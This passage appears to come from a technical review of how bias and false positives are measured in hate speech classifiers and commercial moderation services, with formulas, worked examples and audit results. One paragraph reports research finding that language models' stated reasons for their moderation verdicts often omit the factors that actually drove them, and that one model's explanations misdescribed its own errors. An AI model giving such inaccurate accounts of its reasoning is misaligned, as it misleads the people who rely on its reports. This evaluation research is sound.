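Both probabilities refer to texts similar to the original. To estimate each one, the program rewrites random parts of the sentence about 100 times. Necessity is roughly how often the flag disappears when the rewriting changes the word, and sufficiency is roughly how often the flag remains when the rewriting keeps the word and changes others. The method needs only yes-or-no outputs from the classifier.

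Balkır and colleagues generated the replacements with a version of the language model GPT-2 that they trained on about 130,000 harmless texts, because an ordinary language model might complete a sentence about women with another insult. The classifier would then correctly flag the new sentence, and "women" would wrongly appear sufficient to trigger the flag.

They tested six BERT classifiers, using two collections of tweets and one of Reddit posts, known by their first creators as Founta, Davidson and Vidgen. For each collection, they trained one model to detect hate and one to detect abuse of any kind. They measured the necessity and sufficiency of "women" and "Muslims" in explicitly hateful sentences from HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, and made three predictions:

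- Group names will be less necessary for models trained on abuse labels, because abuse need not target a group.
- Models with high sufficiency for a group name will wrongly flag more harmless sentences about that group, such as "I love Muslims".
- Models with low necessity for group names will flag more abuse aimed at other targets, such as individuals or objects.

| Classifier | Necessity (women / Muslims) | Sufficiency (women / Muslims) | Harmless mentions flagged (women / Muslims) | Abuse of individuals flagged |
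|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.82 / 0.89 | 0.29 / 0.81 | 2% / 78% | 15% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.34 / 0.82 | 2% / 78% | 72% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.58 / 0.91 | 0.21 / 0.74 | 2% / 78% | 18% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.43 / 0.41 | 31% / 22% | 28% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.71 / 0.88 | 36% / 82% | 0% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.64 / 0.88 | 42% / 96% | 61% |

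Necessity was lower with abuse labels in five of the six comparisons. The exception was "women" in the Davidson models, where it rose from 0.58 to 0.82.

The prediction about sufficiency also held well. In five models, "Muslims" was much more sufficient than "women", and the same five wrongly flagged far more harmless sentences about Muslims than about women. However, the Vidgen abuse model flagged more harmless sentences about women than the Vidgen hate model did, even though "women" had lower sufficiency in the abuse model.

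The Founta abuse model had the lowest necessity averaged over the two groups and flagged the most abuse of individuals. Those flags are correct for an abuse detector, but the model also flagged 37% of the sentences that insulted objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Vidgen hate model had the highest necessity and flagged none of these sentences.

SHAP gave "Muslims" similar average values in the Founta and Davidson abuse models, 0.39 and 0.37, but the Founta model flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims and the Davidson model 22%. Their sufficiency scores, 0.82 and 0.41, reflected the difference. LIME, which fits a small linear model to the results of deleting random words, did worse. Its average value for "Muslims" in the Davidson hate model was slightly negative, although that model also flagged 78% of the harmless sentences.

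The two scores depend on the quality of the rewriting. Balkır and colleagues report that the new sentences became less natural as the program replaced more parts. Generating them for 120 test sentences took about six hours. Hiding the words instead of rewriting them was faster and led to the same general conclusions.

### Swapping one group for another

A substitution test replaces one identity term with another and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. The same test works with personal names. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, define the counterfactual token fairness gap of a text as the average size of the resulting change:

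gap(x) = average over x′ of | f(x) − f(x′) |

Here x is the original text and x′ is the same text with a different identity term. The gap for a dataset is the average gap over all texts in which a swap is possible.

Their ordinary toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98. With "Muslim" the score was 0.46, with "Jewish" 0.28, with "Christian" 0.04 and with "straight" 0.02. Using only these five sentences, the gap for "gay" is the average of 0.52, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.96, or 0.78. The gap for "straight" is 0.42, although 0.02 is a good score for a harmless sentence. The formula ignores the direction of a change, so a large gap does not show which version the classifier got wrong. A gap of zero does not show that a classifier is accurate either, because a classifier that gave every sentence the same score would also have a gap of zero.

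Hartmann and colleagues subtracted a sentence's score with a minority term from its score with a majority term and kept the sign, so a negative result means that the sentence scored higher with the minority term.

Swapping one identity term for another should sometimes change the score. "That's so gay" is a common insult, while "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected fewer of them among harmless comments, because a harmless comment usually stays harmless when it mentions another group, so they measured harmless and toxic comments separately, using texts of at most ten words or word fragments. The average gap in scores was 0.14 for harmless comments and 0.24 for toxic ones. The larger figure is harder to interpret because some of those changes may have been correct. A change can also be correct for a harmless comment, as when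 a swap turns "black power" into "white power".

Simple swaps can also produce odd sentences. Replacing "Christians" with "Jews" in "Christians go to church" gives "Jews go to church", when the natural counterpart is "Jews go to temple". *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) had a language model make the substitutions. The model produced 15,175 new posts when it could use any replacement term and 21,562 when it had to use one from a list.

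### How three tests can disagree

Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.7 wrongly flags "My Muslim neighbour hates loud music". The scores below are invented.

| Test | Sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | My Muslim neighbour hates loud music | 0.82 |
| Deletion | My neighbour hates loud music | 0.35 |
| Substitution | My Jewish neighbour hates loud music | 0.80 |
| Substitution | My gay neighbour hates loud music | 0.84 |
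| Substitution | My Christian neighbour hates loud music | 0.78 |
| Sufficiency | My Muslim neighbour bakes bread | 0.30 |
| Sufficiency | The Muslim doctor was kind | 0.22 |
| Sufficiency | Muslim students sat the exam | 0.25 |
| Sufficiency | My Muslim uncle fights fires | 0.74 |

Deleting "Muslim" lowers the score by 0.47 and removes the flag, so the word is very important by the deletion measure. Replacing it changes the score by only about 0.03 on average, which means it hardly matters by substitution. Its sufficiency is low, at one flag in four (0.25).

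All three results are correct. The classifier reacts to a group name combined with a hostile verb, even when the group member is doing the hating. It treats these four groups alike, so a test for unequal treatment shows almost no difference. But a substitution test compares only the terms the researcher chose, and adding "elderly" could change that result if "My elderly neighbour hates loud music" scored 0.36.

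### Unnatural sentences and correlated words

Deleting words can create sentences unlike anything in the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this with a classifier trained on single words. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with the marker that BERT uses for a hidden word. The marker never appeared in the classifier's training data, so its score depends largely on chance, such as the random numbers used to start the training. Every importance score then includes this arbitrary score.

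Hase and colleagues reduced the problem by also training classifiers on texts with most of the words hidden, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Outside auditors cannot do this with a commercial service because they cannot retrain it. Hartmann and colleagues used BERT's marker for hidden words in their SHAP tests, and any service not based on BERT may have treated it as ordinary text.

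Replacing a word with a natural alternative can hide the word's effect. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) tested a method that uses BERT to suggest replacements and averages the resulting scores. In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the method mostly replaces "hot" with itself and finds no effect. It would probably also find almost no effect for "Trump" after "Donald", even if the classifier flagged every text containing "Trump".

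Pham and colleagues tested this method on three datasets unrelated to hate speech and found no evidence that it was better than deleting single words. Natural replacements did improve LIME on several measures, but not its agreement with human judgements. LIME removes half the words on average, so unnatural sentences are probably a bigger problem for methods that change many words at once, including SHAP.

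Correlated words make a single word's effect hard to measure, even when every test sentence is natural. Hartmann and colleagues found that Google's service wrongly flagged many harmless texts about Muslims, but swapping Muslim identity terms for majority terms had little effect. They suggest that the service may have reacted to words that often appear alongside the identity terms, such as "Islam". A substitution test leaves those words in place. SHAP has a related weakness, because its usual estimates assume that words occur independently.

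### Reasons that language models give

Asking a large language model to explain its verdict takes much less computation than testing every word, but the reasons it gives may not match what changes the verdict. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the parts of a question that most affected three language models' answers with the parts mentioned in their explanations, and found plausible explanations in which the two did not match.

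In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models on a task close to moderation. Each of 100 artificial prompts combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as profanity or a request for illegal advice. The models rated the risk from 1 to 5 and named the three factors that had influenced them most. The researchers then removed each passage to measure how necessary it was, and removed all the others to measure how sufficient it was.

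The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.43 with necessity and 0.58 with sufficiency, where 1 is perfect agreement. In 26% of responses, a factor the model had not named was more necessary than one it had named, and in 9%, an unnamed factor was more sufficient than a named one. These rates may understate the problem, because when a prompt has three or four risky passages, a correct list of three omits at most one. When the same models chose financial advisers using 18 facts about a client, both rates were about 58%. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. On the risk task, its rate of omissions by the sufficiency measure fell from 25% without reasoning to 3% at the highest reasoning setting.

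Changing only the group named in a sentence can reveal that a hate speech classifier's explanation for its verdict is misleading. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, the model Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups. For 22 of the 30 templates where it made this error, its explanation described the statement as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, yet cited protected status when the same template named at least one other group. Since only the group name had changed, that name must have affected the verdict, regardless of the explanation. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly protects people on the basis of sex did not close the gap.

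## Measuring false positives across groups

Tests on single words show how those words change a classifier's score in particular sentences. Researchers run the classifier on a large test set and compare its error rates to find out whether it wrongly flags texts about one group more often than texts about another.

### Error rates for each identity term

Dixon and colleagues calculate a separate false positive rate for each identity term, t, using only the harmless test comments that contain it:

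FPR_t = flagged harmless comments containing t / all harmless comments containing t

With some 50 terms, this gives 50 rates. The false positive equality difference combines them into one number:

false positive equality difference = Σ over all terms | FPR − FPR_t |

Here FPR is the false positive rate for the whole test set. In an invented example, a test set has five terms with 100 harmless comments each, and their false positive rates are 2%, 4%, 4%, 10% and 30%. The overall rate is 10%, the distances from it are 0.08, 0.06, 0.06, 0 and 0.20, and their sum is 0.40. The false negative equality difference is the same sum calculated from false negative rates, the share of toxic comments that the classifier misses.

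Like the counterfactual token fairness gap, this measure ignores direction and can be zero for a bad classifier. The three terms with unusually few errors add as much to the total as the one with 30%. Because the measure is a sum, it also grows with the number of terms. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) fitted 22 published bias measures into a common framework and found that some divide by the number of groups while others, including this one, do not.

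Published values are therefore easy to misread. Dixon and colleagues report 74.13 for their original model, but rates between 0 and 1 cannot add up to more than about 50 over 50 terms. They trained each model ten times, so the figure is probably a total for all ten, or about 7.4 each. That would be close to the 7.69 that *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) reports for a single RoBERTa model trained on Wikipedia comments. A total of 7.69 over roughly 50 terms is an average distance of about 0.15 per term.

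Chance also inflates the sum. Suppose a classifier has an underlying false positive rate of 10% for each of 50 terms, and the test set has 50 harmless comments per term. Some terms will show 6% and others 14% by luck, and these differences add up instead of canceling out because the sum uses their absolute values. The expected equality difference is more than 1.6, although the true value is zero.

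Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that the average absolute distance has this upward bias, and show by simulation that other common summaries have it too. They recommend using the variance of the group rates instead, because its bias is easy to subtract:

corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error of the group rates

Uncertainty intervals need a second correction because the usual method, resampling the data, adds its own noise. In simulations with 100 equally treated groups, ordinary 95% intervals around the variance never contained the true value of zero. With both corrections, the intervals contained zero more than 99% of the time.

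### Pinned AUC and why its creators gave it up

Unlike an equality difference, AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Calculating AUC separately for each group can hide bias. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that gives much higher scores to all comments containing "short", toxic or harmless, than to comments containing "tall" or "average". The AUC is 0.93 for each word, because toxic comments containing "short" still outscore harmless ones containing "short". The AUC falls to 0.79 for all the comments together, which reveals a problem but not which word causes it.

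Their solution was pinned AUC. For each term, they mixed comments containing the term with an equal number drawn from the full test set and calculated the AUC of the mixture, which was 0.84 for "tall" and "average" and 0.79 for "short".

In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) advised against using pinned AUC on ordinary data. Borkan's five co-authors had created the metric. They tested the first version of Perspective's toxicity model on a set of template sentences, half of them toxic, and the pinned AUC for "gay" was 0.87. When they deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" and tested the same model again, its pinned AUC rose to 0.91.

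Pinned AUC is a weighted average of four comparisons between toxic and harmless texts: both from the background data, both about the group, toxic texts about the group with harmless background texts, and harmless texts about the group with toxic background texts. False positives show up in the last comparison. In a balanced test set, each comparison has a weight of 25%. After the deletion, two thirds of the "gay" sentences were toxic, and the weight of the last comparison fell to about 17%. This is a serious flaw because real comments mentioning gay people are often unbalanced in the same direction, so pinned AUC understates bias where it is most likely.

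### Five measures that need no threshold

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports the comparisons separately instead of averaging them. In the names of its measures, "positive" means toxic, "negative" means harmless, "subgroup" means texts that mention the group, and "background" means all other texts.

The following invented scores show how the measures work:

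| | Harmless texts | Toxic texts |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Subgroup | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.95 |

Subgroup AUC uses only the second row. Both toxic texts score higher than both harmless ones, so all four pairs are in the right order and the value is 1. A low value would mean the classifier cannot separate toxic from harmless texts about this group.

BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) is the share of pairs in which a toxic background text scores higher than a harmless subgroup text. If two toxic background texts score 0.8 and 0.6, and two harmless subgroup texts score 0.5 and 0.7, the toxic text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the value is 0.75. A low value suggests a risk of false positives for the group.

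BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background texts with toxic subgroup texts. Its value here is 1. A low value suggests false negatives, because toxic texts about the group score no higher than harmless texts about other things.

The average equality gap compares texts that have the same label:

average equality gap = 1/2 − P(a background text scores higher than a subgroup text)

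It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither set tends to score higher. In the example, every harmless subgroup text outscores every harmless background text, so the negative average equality gap is 0.5. The positive gap, for toxic texts, is also 0.5. (Borkan and colleagues also define the gap as an area between two curves, but that formula as printed gives the opposite sign. Their results follow the formula above, in which a positive gap means higher scores for the group.)

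The four AUCs in the example, including the background's own AUC of 1, average 0.94. That looks good even though the classifier has a serious problem with harmless texts about the group.

The first version of Perspective's toxicity model had the same kind of problem on template sentences. Its subgroup AUC for "homosexual" was 0.98, but its BPSN AUC was only 0.43, so a harmless sentence containing the word was more likely than not to score higher than a toxic sentence about another group. The BPSN AUC was 0.57 for "gay" and 0.67 for "lesbian".

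The equality gaps can also detect shifts too small to put texts in the wrong order. "Bisexual" had a BPSN AUC of 0.97 and a negative gap of 0.35, so harmless sentences containing it scored higher than other harmless sentences but rarely higher than toxic ones. Borkan and colleagues say such a shift may not matter for every use. None of the five measures detects a group whose scores are only more spread out than the background's, if the spread doesn't make the scores of toxic and harmless texts overlap.

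### What the threshold changes

Websites still have to choose a threshold, and a good or bad AUC does not tell them what happens there. The eight scores in the example give these error rates:

| Threshold | Harmless background flagged | Harmless subgroup flagged | Toxic background missed | Toxic subgroup missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
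| 0.55 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

At 0.55, the classifier makes no mistakes on background texts but flags half of the harmless texts about the group. At 0.75, the difference in false positives disappears, but the classifier misses half of the toxic background texts. An audit that reported only false positives would miss these errors. No threshold removes all the errors, because one harmless text about the group scores higher (0.7) than a toxic background text (0.6).

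Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which the false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary Wikipedia comments. This treats different models alike, but the results are of little use for estimating errors on a website that removes only comments scoring at least 0.9. An audit for such a site should report error rates at the thresholds it uses, with the AUC measures as a guide to performance at other thresholds.

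### Natural comments and templates

All these measures need texts with known labels and known groups. The texts can be real comments, which annotators label for toxicity and for the groups they mention, or templates, which are sentences with a blank that researchers fill with different group names.

Borkan and colleagues built the largest natural test set of this kind from 1.8 million comments on the Civil Comments platform, the source that Razo and Kübler later sampled. Annotators labelled all the comments for toxicity and about 450,000 for references to groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or disability. Because people did the labelling, the set includes comments that refer to a group without naming it, such as those about "same-sex marriage", which a search for identity terms would miss.

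Overall, 8% of the comments were toxic, compared with 14% of those about women, 21% of those about transgender people and 28% of those about gay people. Differences this large would distort pinned AUC but do not distort the newer measures in the same way, because each newer measure compares only one class of text about the group with one class of other text.

Borkan and colleagues found lower scores and more variation between groups on these comments than on templates. Perspective's bias towards toxicity was strongest for comments about Black, gay and Jewish people and weakest for those about men, Christians and Asian people. The first model's scores for harmless and toxic short comments about gay people overlapped almost completely.

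Natural comments cannot easily show why the rates differ. Harmless comments about gay people may be more heated than harmless comments about Christians, or quote more insults, and either could raise their scores even if the word "gay" had no effect. Annotators may also have mislabeled some comments. The rates are also harder to estimate for small groups. The set has 53,429 comments about women but only 1,291 about heterosexual people, of which about 1,000 are harmless.

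Templates fix the wording, so a difference in results between two groups must come from the group names. Dixon and colleagues used templates to make 77,000 sentences, half of them harmless, such as "I am" followed by an identity term, and half toxic, such as "I hate all" followed by one. The labels are hardly in doubt, and every term has the same number of examples.

A few sentence patterns can determine the result of a template test. Seshadri and colleagues tested a later version of these sentences, built from five patterns. One pattern, "[name] is a [adjective] [identity]", produced 72,000 of the 75,700 sentences. The researchers wrote 43 variants that kept roughly the same meaning, for example by changing "is" to "can be described as". With these variants, the false positive equality difference fell from 7.69 to 5.78, and the false negative equality difference rose from 1.22 to 2.77. Across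 the original patterns, the false positive equality difference ranged from 1.96 to 19.2. The ranking of two classifiers could therefore depend on which sentences a researcher wrote.

### HateCheck

HateCheck (2021) is a much more varied template test. It covers 29 functions that a hate speech detector should be able to handle, 18 for hateful texts and 11 for harmless texts that resemble hate. The functions come from a review of earlier research and interviews with people from civil society organisations. Annotators checked the test cases.

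| Topic | Hateful cases | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Derogation | strong negative emotion; negative description; dehumanisation; implicit derogation | |
| Threats | direct threats; statements that a group should be harmed | |
| Slurs | slurs used as abuse | words that look like slurs; reclaimed slurs |
| Profanity | profanity in hate | profanity without hate |
| Pronouns | hate that refers to the group by a pronoun, in the same sentence or a later one | |
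| Negation | hate expressed by negating something positive | negated hate |
| Phrasing | hate phrased as a question; as an opinion | |
| Group names | | neutral statements; positive statements |
| Counter speech | | objections that quote hate; that refer to it |
| Other targets | | abuse of objects; of individuals; of unprotected groups |
| Spelling | five kinds of altered spelling | |

Of the 3,728 cases, 2,563 are hateful and 1,165 are harmless. Most name one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* counts 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups, 325 hateful and 96 harmless.

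The neutral and positive statements are the most direct test of whether a group name is enough to cause a flag. Each group has 18 neutral and 27 positive statements, and Balkır and colleagues' false positive rates for women and Muslims, described earlier, come from these 45 sentences. One extra flag raises a group's rate by 2.2 percentage points, so small differences between groups mean little.

HateCheck tested four classifiers: a BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets, another trained on the Founta tweets, Perspective API, and SiftNinja, a commercial service from Two Hat. For Perspective, it used the score for attacks on identity, with a threshold of 0.5.

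| Classifier | Hateful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Davidson tweets | 75.5% | 64.0% |
| BERT, Founta tweets | 65.5% | 51.5% |
| Perspective | 89.5% | 51.8% |
| SiftNinja | 9.0% | 13.4% |

Three of the four classifiers flagged more than half of the harmless cases. These cases were chosen because they are easy to mistake for hate, so the rates do not estimate how often the classifiers would flag ordinary harmless posts. SiftNinja flagged few harmless cases mainly because it flagged very little overall, and it flagged them more often than hateful ones.

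The creators also reported each classifier's accuracy on the 421 shared templates:

| Group | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 23.0% |
| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% | 26.4% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% | 25.9% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 26.6% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% | 23.0% |
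| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 27.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 25.9% |

The Davidson model made about twice as many errors on cases about women as on cases about other groups, and the Founta model was least accurate on cases about disabled people. Perspective was almost equally accurate across groups. But 77.2% of the shared cases are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would have been correct 77.2% of the time for every group, only slightly less often than Perspective. A program that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of 22.8%, about the same as SiftNinja.

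Since most of the cases are hateful, low accuracy for a group mainly reflects missed hate, not false positives. For women, accuracy is low but false positives are also relatively rare. Balkır and colleagues' own hate classifier, also trained on the Davidson tweets, wrongly flagged far fewer of the neutral and positive statements about women than about Muslims. A model that hardly reacts to the word "women" will rarely flag harmless sentences about them but will miss much of the abuse.

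False positive rates across all of HateCheck can also mislead, because it includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. A classifier that flags every reclaimed slur will appear biased against those groups, even if it treats their ordinary names the same as other groups' names. Comparing only the shared templates avoids this, but leaves out an error that matters to the people who use such words. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages and omits reclaimed slurs and words that look like slurs, since most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

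Developers can also train a model to pass the test without improving it in general. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained classifiers on parts of the suite, and their performance on ordinary hate speech data fell because they had adapted to the style of HateCheck's sentences. Failing the neutral and positive statements is good evidence of a problem, but a classifier that passes them may still wrongly flag a long, angry and harmless comment about the same group.

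### When a ratio says more than a difference

Suppose one classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments about a group and 2% of other harmless comments, while another flags 50% and 42%. The difference is 8 percentage points for both, but the ratio is 5 for the first and 1.2 for the second. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues that differences understate disparities when errors are rare, because they ignore the baseline. Errors are usually rare in moderation, since most harmless comments on most websites stay up.

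An update can improve a classifier by one measure and worsen it by the other. If it cuts the false positive rate from 20% to 8% for comments about the group and from 10% to 2% for other comments, the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6, but the ratio doubles from 2 to 4. Harmless comments of both kinds are flagged less often, but one about the group is now four times as likely to be flagged as another.

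A ratio also depends on which outcome it compares. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule requires the ratio of two groups' selection rates to be at least 0.8. If the outcome is the share of harmless comments left up, 90% for the group and 98% for others, the ratio is 0.92 and the classifier passes, even though its false positive rates, 10% and 2%, differ by a factor of five.

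The difference is better than the ratio for estimating how many people a problem affects. Among 10,000 harmless comments about the group, a difference of 8 percentage points means 800 more wrongful flags than at the background rate, whether that rate is 2% or 42%. Ratios also become unstable when the background rate is close to zero. In the eight-score example, a threshold of 0.55 gives false positive rates of 50% and 0%, so the ratio is undefined. Three flags in 1,000 comments versus one in 1,000 gives a ratio of 3, but a difference of two flags could easily be due to chance.

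A ratio of false positive rates doesn't show how high the rates are. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) reports that a system's false positive rates for two sensitive groups were 5.3 and 2.18 times as high as for everyone outside each group, but omits the rates themselves because they were sensitive. The ratio of 5.3 could mean rates of 0.53% and 0.1%, or 53% and 10%.

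## Neutral mentions of groups flagged as hateful

Research models, commercial services and, less often, the language models of 2026 have wrongly flagged harmless sentences that name a group. Words for women and men were an early example. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues, 2022) cites *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Park, Shin and Fung, 2018) as evidence that gender terms lead to false positives. Yee and colleagues' own audit found many more such words in the errors of a model that Twitter was using to decide which tweets to recommend.

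### Twitter's recommendation filter

The model scored tweets for "marginal abuse", meaning content that might harm people but broke none of Twitter's rules. Twitter left tweets with high scores up but stopped recommending them to people who did not follow the author, and it used the scores to help rank replies. A false positive therefore meant fewer people read the author's tweet.

Yee and colleagues at Twitter looked for the affected words without first listing groups. They took tweets from April to August 2021, each labelled by five annotators, and picked out the harmless ones that the model had flagged. They trained a simple linear model to predict these errors from the words in a tweet, then read through the 350 words with the largest weights, out of a vocabulary of 6,313. These included "gay", "lesbian", "trans", "muslim", "jewish", "black", "white", "woman", "man" and "deaf", along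 with reclaimed slurs, country names and political words.

A list like this shows which words accompany false positives, but not how often each word causes one. The linear model compared the false positives with all other tweets, so a word common in heated arguments could get a large weight even if it had no effect on Twitter's model.

Yee and colleagues measured severity using Borkan and colleagues' AUC measures on tweets from early 2022. BPSN AUC is low when harmless tweets containing a word score higher than abusive tweets without it. The best and worst keywords differed by 0.317 on this measure, but by only 0.110 on BNSP AUC, the counterpart for missed abuse, so the choice of word mattered much more for false positives than for false negatives. The problem was not visible in the model's overall AUC, which was 0.963 on a random sample of English tweets. The keywords also included reclaimed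 slurs and swear words, so the worst one was not necessarily the name of a group.

### Error rates of five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. They used four English datasets, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. ToxiGen contains machine-written text, much of it implying hate without slurs. Civil Comments contains longer comments from news sites. HateXplain contains short posts with mostly explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on implied stereotypes.

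The services flagged these shares of the harmless texts:

| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% |
| Google | 39.1% | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% |

All five services flagged more than 40% of the harmless HateXplain posts. The words that contributed most to these errors included "gay" and "jews", but also "coward", "loser" and "bitch", so many of the posts were probably rude without being hateful. Perspective's low false positive rate on Civil Comments may make it look more accurate than it is, because its developer, Jigsaw, also published that dataset. Its AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments and between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets.

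Google's service had the highest false positive rate on every dataset. On ToxiGen, the rate reached 99% for texts about Jewish people and disabled people, the worst-affected groups. The sample about Jewish people had 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts. The service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones (92.5%).

Some of these flags may come from how the audit used Google's scores. Hartmann and colleagues list "Health" and "Religion & Belief" among the service's categories, though neither topic is harmful in itself. For each text, they used the highest score among the categories that best matched the dataset. If those categories included these two, a harmless sentence about Judaism or deafness could be flagged merely for its topic.

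This would also explain why replacing Muslim terms with majority ones hardly changed Google's scores, since a sentence with a Christian term is still about religion.

### How much the group's name contributes

High error rates on texts about a group can have causes other than the group's name. To test the effect of the name itself, Hartmann and colleagues ran substitution tests that paired 34 minority terms with majority counterparts, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian". They made 25,738 pairs of texts from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain posts.

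Most minority terms raised the scores, often slightly. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised them on every service and in every sample. The strongest effect overall was on Amazon's service, for Muslim and Jewish terms, but only in harmless sentences. Scores on OpenAI's service changed least. Terms for women and Black people had fairly small effects, and terms for Latino people usually scored lower than "white".

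These results depend on which groups are compared. Averaged over the five services, "Being Black is fun" scored 0.31 and "Being White is fun" scored 0.33, so this comparison shows no bias against Black people. But "Being Male is fun" scored only 0.18, so both racial terms may raise the score, which comparing them with each other cannot show.

The natural sentences also provide little evidence about harmless mentions. Annotators had labelled 85% of the HateXplain sentences containing the 34 terms as hate speech. Of the 4,140 sentences with Muslim terms, they had labelled 97% as hate speech, leaving about 120 harmless ones. Only 31 sentences, hateful or harmless, contained a term for disabled people.

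Two of the researchers also read 928 false positives from ToxiGen and HateXplain. They counted a false positive as a neutral mention if the text was otherwise neutral and the SHAP values attributed the flag to the group's name. Neutral mentions made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives, 20% of Amazon's, 18% of Google's, 15% of OpenAI's and 6% of Perspective's. Text that described a hateful event or topic without endorsing it was also common, and accounted for 35% of Google's false positives.

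Neutral mentions are a substantial minority of the false positives on these datasets. The percentages are shares of each service's errors, and Google's 18% is a share of a much higher error rate than OpenAI's 15%. The percentages also depend on judgement. When the two readers coded the same texts independently, their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful.

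These are results for services as they stood in 2024. OpenAI has since replaced the model that Hartmann and colleagues tested.

### The speech suppression ratio

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, measured how much more often services flag harmless texts about a group than harmless texts in general:

speech suppression ratio = false positive rate for the group / overall false positive rate

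A ratio of 1 means that texts about the group are flagged at the overall rate. Because the overall rate includes texts about the group, the ratio understates the difference between those texts and the rest. For example, if a fifth of the harmless texts are about one group, and a service flags 50% of those and 10% of the rest, the overall rate is 18%. The ratio is then 2.8, although a text about the group is five times as likely to be flagged as another text.

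Perspective and Google return scores but no flags. For these two, Proebsting and colleagues took the highest category score for each harmless text, found the median for the group, and divided it by the median for all harmless texts. This version can be high even if no text comes near the threshold. For example, medians of 0.03 and 0.01 give a ratio of 3. They calculated both versions for OpenAI, which returns scores and flags.

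The other two systems were Llama Guard and Anthropic's Claude, which they prompted with moderation instructions that Anthropic had published. They ran all five systems on about 544,000 comments, posts and template sentences, and on 23,722 texts closer to what people write with generative AI, most of them summaries of films and television episodes. These are the groups with the highest ratio in each collection:

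| System | Comments and posts | Plot summaries and similar texts |
|---|---|---|
| Google, scores | non-Christian religions, 1.20 | non-Christian religions, 3.58 |
| Perspective, scores | LGBT people, 1.58 | men, 1.22 |
| OpenAI, scores | non-Christian religions, 3.26 | women, 1.88 |
| OpenAI, flags | non-Christian religions, 2.19 | men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard, flags | white people, 2.33 | non-Christian religions, 2.35 |
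| Claude, flags | white people, 1.97 | men, 2.96 |

Perspective came closest to equal treatment. The highest ratio in the table, 5.05, is OpenAI's for texts about men. It is high partly because OpenAI flagged only about 3% of all harmless texts in that collection. The ratio implies that OpenAI flagged about 15% of the harmless texts about men, while Claude flagged about 25%.

Most of those texts are plot summaries, and the word "men" probably didn't trigger the flags. Proebsting and colleagues counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode was rated suitable for viewers of 13 or 14. They read 50 false positives per system from this collection and found violence in 32 of Claude's and 29 of OpenAI's. If films about men contain more shootings, a service that flags violence will flag them more often, regardless of which names appear in the plot.

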